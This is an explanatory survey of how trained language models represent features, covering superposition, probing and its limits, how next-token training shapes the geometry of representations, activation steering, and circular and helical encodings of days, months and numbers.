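# Distributed and superposed representations in trained language models

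## Tokens, activations and features

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are whole words, or fragments of longer and rarer ones. Between input and output, the model represents the text only as lists of numbers. Training produces these lists without anyone designing them, so researchers have to run experiments to find out what information they hold and in what format.

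### One sentence through a transformer

The transformer is the standard architecture for language models. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain it with the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". A model given this text must predict the next token.

It starts by looking up each token in an embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary, and adding a code for the token's position. The result is a vector of $m$ numbers. In the original transformer, $m$ was 512; *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a range from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The row for "it" is the same in every sentence, so at this stage the vector contains no information about chickens or roads.

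An activation vector is the list of numbers that the model holds at one layer for one token position. Each layer reads the current vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. This running total, which all the layers share, is called the residual stream. The layers are grouped into 12 to 96 or more blocks, each containing an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer.

Attention moves information between tokens. An attention layer has several heads working in parallel. For each token, a head computes a query vector $q$, and for that token and every earlier token $j$ it computes a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. The dot product of $q$ and $k_j$, divided by the square root of the key's number of dimensions, gives a relevance score for token $j$. A softmax (exponentiate every score, then divide by the total) turns the scores into positive weights that sum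 to one. The head then adds up the value vectors using these weights, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream at the current token. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, the current token is "it", and the tokens "chicken" and "road" get high weights because the pronoun could refer to either. The vector at "it" may well carry information about both nouns, since the words that would settle the reference, such as "was too tired" or "was too wide", come later.

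The feed-forward block, or MLP, works on each position separately:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Each hidden unit in this formula is a neuron, which outputs a single number. The original transformer had 2,048 neurons per block for its 512-dimensional stream.

After the last block, one more matrix converts the final vector at "it" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns those scores into probabilities.

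Training compares the probabilities with the text as somebody actually wrote it. The loss at one position is

$$L = -\ln p(\text{actual next token})$$

If the next token is "was" and the model gave it a probability of 0.25, the loss is $-\ln 0.25 = \ln 4$, about 1.39. A probability of 0.5 would give a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 1 would give a loss of 0. Training adjusts the model's weights in small steps to lower the average loss over a huge amount of text. In its plain form, the loss depends only on the output probabilities, not directly on the intermediate activation vectors. Any structure in those vectors is there because it helped with prediction, or as a by-product of the architecture and the training procedure.

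### Features and their directions

By the upper layers, the vector at "it" must support a good guess about the next token, which depends on the language of the text, the pronoun being singular, a verb being due, and the two nouns the pronoun could refer to. Such a property is usually called a feature, meaning something about the input, such as "is in French", whose value the model represents. This definition is loose, and in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions without committing to any.

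The simplest account of how one vector can hold many features is addition. Give each feature $i$ a value $f_i$, which is zero when the feature is absent, and a feature direction $w_i$, which is a vector of the same length as the activation. Then the activation vector is

$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i w_i$$

where $d$ is the number of features. If the text is in French, the model adds the "French" direction, scaled by the feature's value; if it isn't, that term drops out. Only this last step has to be linear. The value $f_i$ can itself be a complicated function of the text, and working out whether a passage is sarcastic, say, may take many layers before anything gets added. The formula is also a hypothesis about trained models. It suits an architecture whose layers communicate by adding vectors to a shared stream, but that doesn't make it true of every concept.

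### Local, distributed, polysemantic, superposed

In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) describe two basic ways a network that holds a set of concepts can represent them. A local code gives each item its own unit, while a distributed code represents each item as a pattern of activity over many units, each of which takes part in representing many items. They granted that local codes are easier to understand and build, but argued for distributed codes because they use a network of simple units efficiently. A network can also combine the two, for example by having separate modules for mental images and sentence structure, with distributed patterns inside each module.

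The term "distributed" covers quite different codes. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) illustrates this with coloured shapes, an example borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Four colours and four shapes give sixteen possible objects. A local code uses sixteen neurons, one for each object, such as "red circle". A second code uses eight neurons, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a red circle activates two of them. This code is distributed because two neurons together represent each object and each neuron helps to represent four objects, though each neuron still has one plain meaning. A third code numbers the objects in binary and uses only four neurons. It is also distributed, but each neuron responds to a mix of objects with little in common.

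A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated properties of the input. A layer can contain polysemantic neurons even when it has room for all its features, as a small calculation shows.

Take two neurons and two features, "is in French" with value $f_1$ and "mentions a dog" with value $f_2$. Put them on the directions $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0, 1)$. The first neuron's output is $f_1$, the second's is $f_2$, and both are easy to interpret. Now turn both directions by 45 degrees:

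$$w_1 = (0.71,\ 0.71), \qquad w_2 = (-0.71,\ 0.71)$$

The first neuron's output becomes $0.71(f_1 - f_2)$ and the second's $0.71(f_1 + f_2)$. Each neuron now responds to both French and dogs, so anyone inspecting them one at a time would call both polysemantic. But the directions are still perpendicular, because their dot product is $-0.5 + 0.5 = 0$. Taking the dot product of the activation with $w_1$ gives back $f_1$ exactly, whatever the value of $f_2$, so the rotation has lost no information.

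*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this rotation to explain why superposition should be defined in terms of feature directions rather than neurons. Under the definition it adopts, features are in superposition when their directions overlap, meaning that each has a nonzero dot product with at least one other, and a single readout can still recover all their values to within a stated error. The rotated pair is not in superposition because its directions don't overlap. Adding a third feature to the same plane makes some overlap unavoidable, because a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues used the word more simply, for a network that represents more features than it has dimensions. They trained small artificial networks that do this, which is possible because features can be recovered even when their directions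 overlap.

Whether a code is distributed depends on how items are spread over units, whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on what it responds to, and whether a code is superposed depends on the angles between directions and what a readout can recover. The rotated pair is distributed and polysemantic but not superposed.

The choice of axes matters more in some parts of a transformer than in others. The ReLU in the feed-forward block acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special, so it is reasonable to ask what a single neuron represents. The residual stream has no such axes. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) points out that if the whole stream is rotated, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is rotated to match, the model behaves identically.

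### Readable, identified, used

A trained model's features are not known in advance, so researchers have to test for them. One common tool is the probe, a small readout trained on stored activation vectors to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, while the language model stays fixed. Another is the intervention, in which researchers change an activation and measure the effect on the output. They might delete a direction, add one, or replace the activation with one from a different input, which is called patching.

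The two tools support claims of different strength. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature, and three grades cover most of the ground:

- **Readable:** some readout recovers the property from the activation better than a guess made without looking at it.
- **Identified:** researchers have found the direction $w_i$ itself, as opposed to some combination of numbers that happens to track the property.
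- **Used:** changing the feature changes the model's output in the way its supposed role predicts.

Early work on probes largely assumed that if a probe could read information from a model's representations, the model used that information, as Belinkov (2021) observes in *Probing Classifiers*. This inference can fail at several points.

A probe's high accuracy sometimes reflects what the probe itself has learned rather than what the model represents. Belinkov reports that probes recover a good deal even from networks with random weights, so an accuracy of 88% means little without a baseline. As a control, Hewitt and Liang assign labels to words at random and train the same probe on them. A flexible probe can often memorise these labels too, in which case its high score on the real ones is weak evidence about the model. Linear probes tend to show a bigger accuracy gap between the real and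 random tasks, which is one reason researchers favour them.

A probe can also detect a property that the model doesn't represent separately, by using other information in the activation. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of grammatical categories. An activation that identifies a word also indicates its likely part of speech, so a probe can score well on "noun" when the model has stored only which word it is. Similarly, in Olah's sixteen-neuron code, a linear probe for "red" works perfectly by adding up the four neurons for red objects, although no part of the code is a feature for red.

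*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that later layers may never use a property that a probe can decode. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for this in BERT, an older transformer that predicts words from the context on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common label. Then they passed the resulting vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer.

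Whether a word begins a phrase could be read from BERT's representations with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Deleting this information left word-prediction accuracy at 94%. Fine-grained part of speech could be read with 90% accuracy, and deleting it cut word prediction from 94% to 12%. This meant deleting 585 directions. Deleting the same number at random cut accuracy to 56%, so the number of directions explains only part of the loss. The starting accuracy was high because BERT could see the word it was predicting. With the word hidden, it was about 57%, and the contrast between phrase starts and part of speech held. Deleting grammatical dependency labels cut accuracy to 7%, but deleting as many random directions cut it to 12%, so little of that drop can be attributed to the labels themselves. The result for phrase boundaries doesn't prove that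 BERT never uses them, because Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have done so.

Later models show the same gap. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), when a model picked the wrong one of several competing values, a probe on the final layer still recovered the right value 74% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that relations between broader and narrower concepts were linearly readable in all four models it covers. The directions it found also influenced the predicted words fairly strongly in two Llama models, but often had little influence in Qwen3 14B.

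A direction can affect a model's output even when most of the components the probe relies on have little effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a 2024 model, which was instructed to answer factual questions falsely. They split the activations into components with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds activations from a long learned list of directions. Of the 100 components most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive. Deleting components on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting the same number of components found only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. The high figure is to be expected because the shared components were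 chosen partly for their influence on the answer, and on held-out statements the gap shrank to 12% against 8.5%. The small effect of the components most aligned with the probe is more informative.

A failed probe is no more conclusive than a successful one, because the property may need a nonlinear readout or the probe may target the wrong thing. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image models that count objects, probes recovered little about the count from some middle-layer activations, yet patching in those activations from another image changed the model's answer. Patching alone shows that the activations affect the answer, but not whether they carry the count itself or an intermediate signal that later layers turn into a count.

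## How predicting the next token shapes the vectors

The training loss depends only on next-token probabilities, but the model computes those probabilities from its activation vectors, so training to reduce prediction errors also changes those vectors.

### From the loss to the vectors

The matrix at the end of the model, called the output matrix here, has one row of $m$ numbers, $u_w$, for each token $w$. If $h$ is the final activation vector at some position, the score of token $w$ and its softmax probability are

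$$s_w = u_w \cdot h, \qquad p_w = \frac{e^{s_w}}{\sum_v e^{s_v}}$$

When the actual next token is $y$, the loss is $-\ln p_y = -s_y + \ln \sum_v e^{s_v}$. Its derivative with respect to each score is the predicted probability minus the actual one:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_w} = p_w - q_w$$

Here $q_w$ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all the others. In the sentence about the chicken, if the model gave "was" a probability of 0.25, the gradient on the score of "was" is $-0.75$. The gradient for a wrong token given a probability of 0.1 is $+0.1$. Training moves against the gradient, so the score of "was" goes up and every other score goes down in proportion to the probability the model gave that token. If the same context occurs many times, $q_w$ averages to the share of occurrences in which $w$ comes next, and the average gradient is zero only when the predicted probabilities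 match those shares.

The chain rule passes these errors on to the vectors. The directions that lower the loss are

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \sum_w (q_w - p_w)\,u_w, \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_w} = (q_w - p_w)\,h$$

Training moves the context's vector $h$ towards the vectors of tokens to which the model gives too little probability and away from those to which it gives too much. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes each prediction as also pulling the correct token's vector towards $h$ and pushing every other token's vector away, so groups of tokens drift along shared directions.

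Training therefore pushes the vectors of contexts with similar continuations in similar ways. If the predictions match the actual next-token shares, every pair of tokens satisfies $(u_w - u_v)\cdot h = \ln(q_w/q_v)$. When the differences between token vectors span all $m$ dimensions, at most one $h$ solves these equations. Two contexts with the same next-token probabilities must then have the same final vector, however different their wording.

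This argument applies only to the last layer. Attention at later positions also uses the vectors in earlier layers, so training can favour keeping information in those vectors that doesn't affect the prediction of the next token.

### A table of log-probabilities

Next-token prediction can also be seen as fitting a huge table. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai et al., 2017) defines a table with one row for each context and one column for each token, whose entries are the logarithms of the true next-token probabilities. If the context vectors are the rows of a matrix $H$ and the token vectors are the rows of a matrix $U$, the model's scores are the entries of $HU^\top$. Adding a constant to a whole row of scores leaves the softmax unchanged, so the model's predictions are exactly right when $HU^\top$ equals the table up to an added constant for each row.

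The width $m$ limits how well the factors $H$ and $U$ can reproduce the table, because each has only $m$ columns. A table's rank is the smallest number of columns that two such factors need to reproduce it. If $m$ is less than the table's rank minus one, the model must get at least one context wrong, whatever its earlier layers compute.

The rank for natural language can't be measured, because nobody knows the true probabilities. Yang and colleagues suspected that it was far above the few hundred dimensions then in use. To test this indirectly, they built a model that averages several softmaxes, so that the number of dimensions no longer limits the rank. On a standard news corpus, it reduced perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, from 51.1 for the best earlier model to 47.7, with slightly fewer parameters. This fits their suspicion, though mixing softmaxes may also help for other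 reasons.

A small invented table shows what the fitting does. Each row gives the probabilities of four possible next words:

| Context | "barked" | "slept" | "bloomed" | "wilted" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The puppy" | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| "The elderly hound" | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| "The rosebud" | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| "The week-old bouquet" | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.63 |

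The logarithms in the first row are $-0.46$, $-1.31$, $-2.66$ and $-3.51$. Subtracting their average, which the softmax ignores, leaves $1.52$, $0.67$, $-0.67$ and $-1.52$. The other rows contain the same four numbers in a different order. Two dimensions are enough to reproduce all sixteen entries, up to rounding:

| Context | Vector $h$ | Token | Vector $u_w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The puppy" | (1.10, 0.42) | "barked" | (1, 1) |
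| "The elderly hound" | (1.10, −0.42) | "slept" | (1, −1) |
| "The rosebud" | (−1.10, 0.42) | "bloomed" | (−1, 1) |
| "The week-old bouquet" | (−1.10, −0.42) | "wilted" | (−1, −1) |

The score of "barked" after "The puppy", for example, is $1.10 + 0.42 = 1.52$. The first coordinate separates animals from plants and the second separates young from old, although the table labels neither distinction. Each context is just a row, so the fitting procedure doesn't use the words inside it and groups contexts entirely by the words that follow them.

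The gradient also moves the vectors for the puppy and the hound in similar directions. If the model starts by giving every word a probability of 0.25, the errors in the first two rows push both vectors towards the two animal verbs and away from the two plant verbs. The pushes differ mainly in how strongly they move the vectors towards "barked" and "slept".

A model with only one dimension could keep either the animal–plant coordinate or the age coordinate. With the animal–plant coordinate, it could predict 0.45 for each suitable verb and 0.05 for each unsuitable one, for an average loss of 1.02. Keeping the age coordinate instead would give a loss of 1.30. The full two-dimensional model reaches 0.94, so most of the benefit comes from the animal–plant distinction, which changes the probabilities most.

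The loss alone doesn't determine the angles between vectors. If we divide the first coordinate of every context vector by ten and multiply the first coordinate of every token vector by ten, all the scores stay the same, and so does the loss. But the cosine similarities can change. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Before the change, the puppy has a similarity of 0.74 with the hound and $-0.74$ with the rosebud. Afterwards these become $-0.87$ and $0.87$, so the puppy is grouped with the rosebud. Explaining the geometry of a trained model therefore requires something besides the loss, such as how gradient descent moves from its starting point.

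### Why concepts become directions

The factorisation view is older than the transformer. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, analysed word2vec, a method that gives each word one fixed vector. Word2vec learns to distinguish pairs of words that occurred near each other from pairs drawn at random. By setting the derivative of its objective to zero, they found that the best dot product for a word $w$ and a neighbouring word $c$ is

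$$w \cdot c = \ln\frac{P(w,c)}{P(w)P(c)} - \ln n$$

where $n$ is the number of random pairs per real pair. The first term, called pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. For a related training method, the corresponding quantity is the logarithm of $P(w \mid c)$, again minus a constant, which is very close to the language-model table above.

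The derivation assumes vectors long enough for every dot product to take its best value independently. Vectors used in practice are much too short for that, and the formula doesn't determine which approximation training produces. The approximation matters. When Levy and Goldberg factorised a version of the matrix directly, using the standard method of least squares, the resulting vectors did worse than word2vec's on analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen".

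Those analogies work when the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is parallel to the difference between those for "man" and "woman", so that gender has its own direction. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, asked why next-token training would produce this. In their mathematical model, text reflects a set of yes-or-no concepts. The next token determines all of them, while a context such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines some, such as royalty, and leaves others open, such as gender.

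The first of their two mechanisms concerns contexts that leave gender open. Suppose the odds of a male word against its female counterpart are the same in all of these contexts and for every pair of words. Then $(u_{\text{king}} - u_{\text{queen}})\cdot h$ and $(u_{\text{man}} - u_{\text{woman}})\cdot h$ equal the same constant for every such context vector $h$, so the two vector differences must agree in every direction that these context vectors span. The assumption holds if the concepts are statistically independent, but in real text they often aren't.

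The second mechanism does not require this balance. When a context settles gender, words of the wrong gender have a probability of zero. A softmax can only approach zero, so gradient descent keeps widening the gap between the scores of the right and wrong words. As the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" grows, its direction converges on the direction that separates male contexts from female ones by the widest margin. That direction depends on the contexts and is the same for every pair of words, so all the male–female differences point the same way.

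Jiang and colleagues prove this for a simplified loss on a single concept, with context vectors that either stay fixed or start out perpendicular and equally long. Their model also gives every combination of concepts its own token, whereas in real text one word can have several meanings and many combinations have no word. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the differences for each concept had average cosine similarities between 0.97 and 1.00. In LLaMA-2, a 2023 language model, the difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences aligned better with the matching token difference than with unrelated token differences, but much less closely than in the simulations. This is decent evidence for a tendency, but it is compatible with many concepts not reducing to one direction.

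The result of Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, also depends on zero probabilities. They assume that training can set each context vector freely, that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, and that training brings the loss down to the lowest value the data allow. The scores then split into a finite part, which sets the relative probabilities of the tokens that follow a context, and a part that grows without limit, which separates those tokens from the ones that never follow it. The growing part eventually determines the direction of the vectors, so contexts with the same set of possible next tokens come to point the same way even if the frequencies differ. If the small probabilities in the invented table were zero, for instance, the puppy and the hound would share the set "barked" and "slept", and their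 vectors would converge on one direction.

A four-layer transformer trained on simplified children's stories matched this prediction well. But it had 128 dimensions for a vocabulary of only 104 tokens, and Zhao and colleagues trained it on about 400 distinct contexts to within about 0.0001 of the minimum loss. Large models have vocabularies of 50,000 tokens or more and usually far fewer dimensions than tokens. Most long contexts also occur only once in their training data, so reaching the minimum loss would mean memorising which token came next in each. Ordinary training doesn't approach the limit the theory describes, and the prediction that frequencies stop mattering is probably the part that applies least to large models.

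In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) use the same framework to identify the concepts. They take a table of ones and zeros showing which tokens can follow each context, subtract each context's average, and break the result into independent patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. For sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is", the strongest pattern separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals. Single patterns don't always have a clear meaning, but combinations pick out categories such as "mammal" and "feline". Under a simpler squared-error loss, the model learns the stronger patterns first.

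### How regularities in text set the geometry

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out the compromise that Levy and Goldberg's formula leaves open. They replaced word2vec's loss with an approximation that is accurate when the vectors are small, used the same vector for a word in both its roles, and chose weights that treat all word pairs alike. Training then amounts to fitting the table

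$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

whose entries measure how far words $i$ and $j$ depart from occurring together at the rate expected by chance. With $m$ dimensions, the vectors end up capturing the $m$ strongest patterns in this table. If training starts from very small vectors, it picks up the patterns one at a time, and a pattern of strength $\lambda$ whose initial size is $s_0^2$ appears after a time of roughly

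$$\tau = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\lambda}{s_0^2}$$

In the invented table, the animal–plant pattern has a strength of about 4.4 and the age pattern about 1.7. If this formula applied there, with an initial size of 0.001, the age distinction would take 2.3 times as long to appear. On two billion tokens of Wikipedia, the simplified method learned in much the same order as word2vec and produced similar vectors. Neither method has attention or layers, so this result doesn't cover vectors that change with context.

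Some patterns in text predict curves rather than isolated directions. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the observation that how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them. The statistics therefore look much the same from every month, and the strongest patterns in such a table are waves. Up to an overall scale, the vector for month $x$ is

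$$\left(a_1\cos\theta,\ a_1\sin\theta,\ a_2\cos 2\theta,\ a_2\sin 2\theta,\ \dots\right), \qquad \theta = \frac{2\pi x}{12}$$

with $a_1 > a_2 > \dots$ in this case, so the two largest dimensions put the months on a circle. Historical years have a beginning and an end, and the same reasoning gives them an open curve. The exact formulas assume evenly spaced items and enough dimensions to hold every pattern in the table.

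Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues then deleted all 144 entries for two months occurring together from their Wikipedia statistics. Vectors with 1,000 dimensions, for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, still arranged the months in a circle in the right order (leaving out the ambiguous "May"). The circle barely changes because thousands of other seasonal words also support it. For instance, "ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August".

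The predicted shapes also appear in large language models. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) report a geometry that tracks human ratings of words. But the proofs apply to models with one fixed vector per word. In a transformer, the circle of months becomes rounder from layer to layer when a prompt makes clear that "May" means the month. The proofs can't account for this effect, and Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues leave it unexplained.

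### The order in which structure appears

Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, found that recurrent language models, which read text one token at a time, learned parts of speech before topics. Researchers can now study the order of learning in transformers by examining checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

*Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) compares the distances between token vectors in the embedding matrix with human judgements of word similarity and with grammatical categories, across 339 checkpoints of two open models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B. Agreement with one set of similarity judgements nearly reached its final level within 10,000 steps, and the match with meaning and grammar peaked at around 15% of training. Frequent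 words and function words such as "the" settled first, while rare words kept traces of their random starting values to the end. This is partly because the prediction error reaches a token's input vector only when that token appears in the current batch of text. During the last 85% of training, the words that moved most were rare, often technical ones, which moved closer to their inflected forms.

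Papadimitriou and Prince found very similar results for the output matrix. A study by He and colleagues measured how fast that matrix changed, rather than how well it matched human judgements. They dated its main reorganisation in three Pythia models to between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. In the smallest of these models, probes could recognise all 35 word categories tested, such as nouns for animals, by step 1,000. OLMo-2-7B changed most between 1% and 3% of the way through training, although that peak wasn't clearly distinguishable from chance.

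This order, with broad and common distinctions first and rare details later, roughly matches the theories. It also fits earlier work, cited by He and colleagues, in which language models first predict from the frequencies of single tokens, then from pairs, and later from longer context. For models that start from small weights, *Context Staircase* (2026) relates changes in the geometry of token embeddings to a hierarchy of probability statistics. But none of these measurements tests the formula for $\tau$ on a large transformer.

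The activation vectors can also encode a distinction before the model's output reflects it. In Pythia-6.9B, a probe could classify the subject of a sentence as singular or plural almost perfectly by training step 512, while the model's choice between "is" and "are" was still at chance. The difference between the two verbs' token vectors did not yet point along the direction in $h$ that encoded the distinction.

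He and colleagues then trained models with 31 million parameters that differed only in how fast the output matrix learned. When it learned faster, predictions caught up sooner with what a probe could read from the activations, in this case how common the next token was. By the end of training, the losses differed by no more than 0.06. The experiment gives little evidence of how large the effect would be in bigger models, because each setting was run only once and the output matrix makes up 42% of all parameters at this size.

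## Concepts as directions, circles and curves

In the formula $h = \sum_i f_i w_i$, every feature has its own direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that trained networks work this way, and much of the probing and editing of models depends on it.

### Some features or all of them

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish two forms of the claim:

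- **Weak form:** networks represent some of the features they use as directions.
- **Strong form:** networks represent all of the features they use as directions.

A single feature that a network uses but doesn't represent as a direction would refute the strong form, while the weak form is compatible with any number of such features. Lee and colleagues doubt that the weak form should be called a hypothesis.

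Whether a feature appears linear can also depend on how researchers define it. In a model trained on moves from the board game Othello, linear probes classified pieces as black or white with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy reached 99% when the probes instead classified pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

### Finding a direction and testing it

The simplest way to find a direction is to collect activations from texts that have a property and texts that lack it, then subtract one average from the other:

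$$v = \bar h_{\text{with}} - \bar h_{\text{without}}$$

Whatever the two sets share on average cancels out. The alternative is to use the weights $r$ of a linear probe, whose output is $r \cdot h$.

Both methods produce a list of $m$ numbers, but *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that the two lists are different kinds of object. Suppose "is in French" has the direction $(1, 0)$ and "is formal" has the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. If formal texts are equally common in both sets, the difference of means points along $(1, 0)$. A probe that reads French without picking up formality needs the weights $(1, -0.75)$, whose dot product with the formality direction is zero. Adding those weights to an activation would raise the French feature by 1.56 but also lower formality by 0.94, so an excellent probe can be a bad tool for changing the model.

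Researchers test a direction by adding it to the activation or by removing it:

$$h' = h + \alpha v \qquad\text{or}\qquad h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\,v$$

Adding is called steering, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The deletions from BERT described earlier are of the second kind. So is the experiment in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023), where deleting a linear subspace erased most of the information about whether a verb was singular or plural.

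Kozlowski and Boutyline ran a steering experiment on two Llama models, with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. They built a direction for each of 32 scales, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, by averaging the differences between ten pairs of antonyms. Then they asked each model which end of a scale it associated with each of 360 words, while steering along a different scale. For example, they could push "piano" towards "beautiful" and measure whether the model became more likely to call it soft. They added the steering vector only at the word's own tokens, at one layer and at a third of the activation's length, so it could affect the answer only through the model's representation of the word.

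The side effects grew with the cosine similarity between the two directions. These directions overlap a lot. Three dimensions capture more than 45% of their variance in the small model and more than 33% in the large one, compared with about 9% for 32 perpendicular directions of equal length. Steering along one concept's direction therefore changes the output for that concept, but also for concepts with similar directions. Steering had less effect on the large model, both on the intended scale and on the others.

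Steering works much better for some concepts than for others. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested difference-of-means vectors on 38 multiple-choice datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety, in six models. They defined steerability as the rate at which the score of the desired answer rises relative to the undesired one as $\alpha$ increases. The best predictor was the squared length of the mean difference divided by the scatter within the two sets:

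$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma_{\text{with}} + \operatorname{Tr}\Sigma_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of each set, and its trace is the sum of the variances over all dimensions. The ratio's correlation with steerability was 0.76. In artificial data with a known true direction, the ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely $v$ matched that direction, and had almost no correlation with how much the features overlapped.

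This suggests that steering often fails because the examples give a poor estimate of the direction. But the evidence from real models is only correlational, and it can't rule out that some of the difficult concepts have no single direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai also didn't check whether steering made the models' free-form text less fluent.

### Days and months on a circle

Any two features can be plotted together in two dimensions, so a real two-dimensional feature has to be more than a pair of separate features. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might split this way, but the points of a circle don't, because one coordinate always carries information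 about the other.

Engels and colleagues grouped similar directions found by sparse autoencoders and looked for irreducible features among the groups. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found one plane in which the days of the week lie in order around a circle and another in which the months do.

Researchers tested whether models use these circles by giving Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". At the token "Monday", they moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. The two coordinates in the plane therefore carry nearly all the information about the starting day that later layers use.

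A difference-of-means vector moves the activation in a straight line, which cuts through the middle when the concept lies on a circle. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared this with steering along a curve fitted through the seven days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering along the curve moved probability from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, while steering in a straight line made it jump between days that aren't adjacent.

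Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue that the circle is seven separate states, although that smooth progression suggests that every position between two days is meaningful. Wurgaft and colleagues had steered at layer 28, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues steered the same model at layer 2, the output changed in steps, barely changing near each day and changing quickly in between.

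They also checked whether the gaps encode the time of day, since Engels and colleagues had seen "very early" and "very late" shift a day towards its neighbours. The shifts did occur, but they were small, and phrases such as "very rainy" produced similar ones. For prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving halfway to the next day on the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along a late–early direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

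This is good evidence against the dial, at least for weekdays. But weekdays are already discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave open whether continuous concepts such as colour behave the same way.

### Numbers on a helix

Addition gives models a reason to use several circles at once. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that three models represent a number $a$ below 100 by nine values: $a$ itself, and the pair

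$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

A circle combined with a steadily growing coordinate makes a helix. The circle with $T = 10$ gives the last digit, and the one with $T = 2$ separates even numbers from odd ones.

In GPT-J, a 2021 model, attention heads copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token of "a + b =". Feed-forward blocks 14 to 18 then turn them into the helix for $a + b$, and later blocks convert that helix into an answer. Adding two numbers corresponds to adding their angles on each circle.

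Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by taking prompts with the wrong first number and replacing the activation at that number with the fitted helix for the right one. This raised the score of the correct sum by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. When the task was to multiply by 1.5, the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the activation, so it doesn't capture everything the model represents about numbers.

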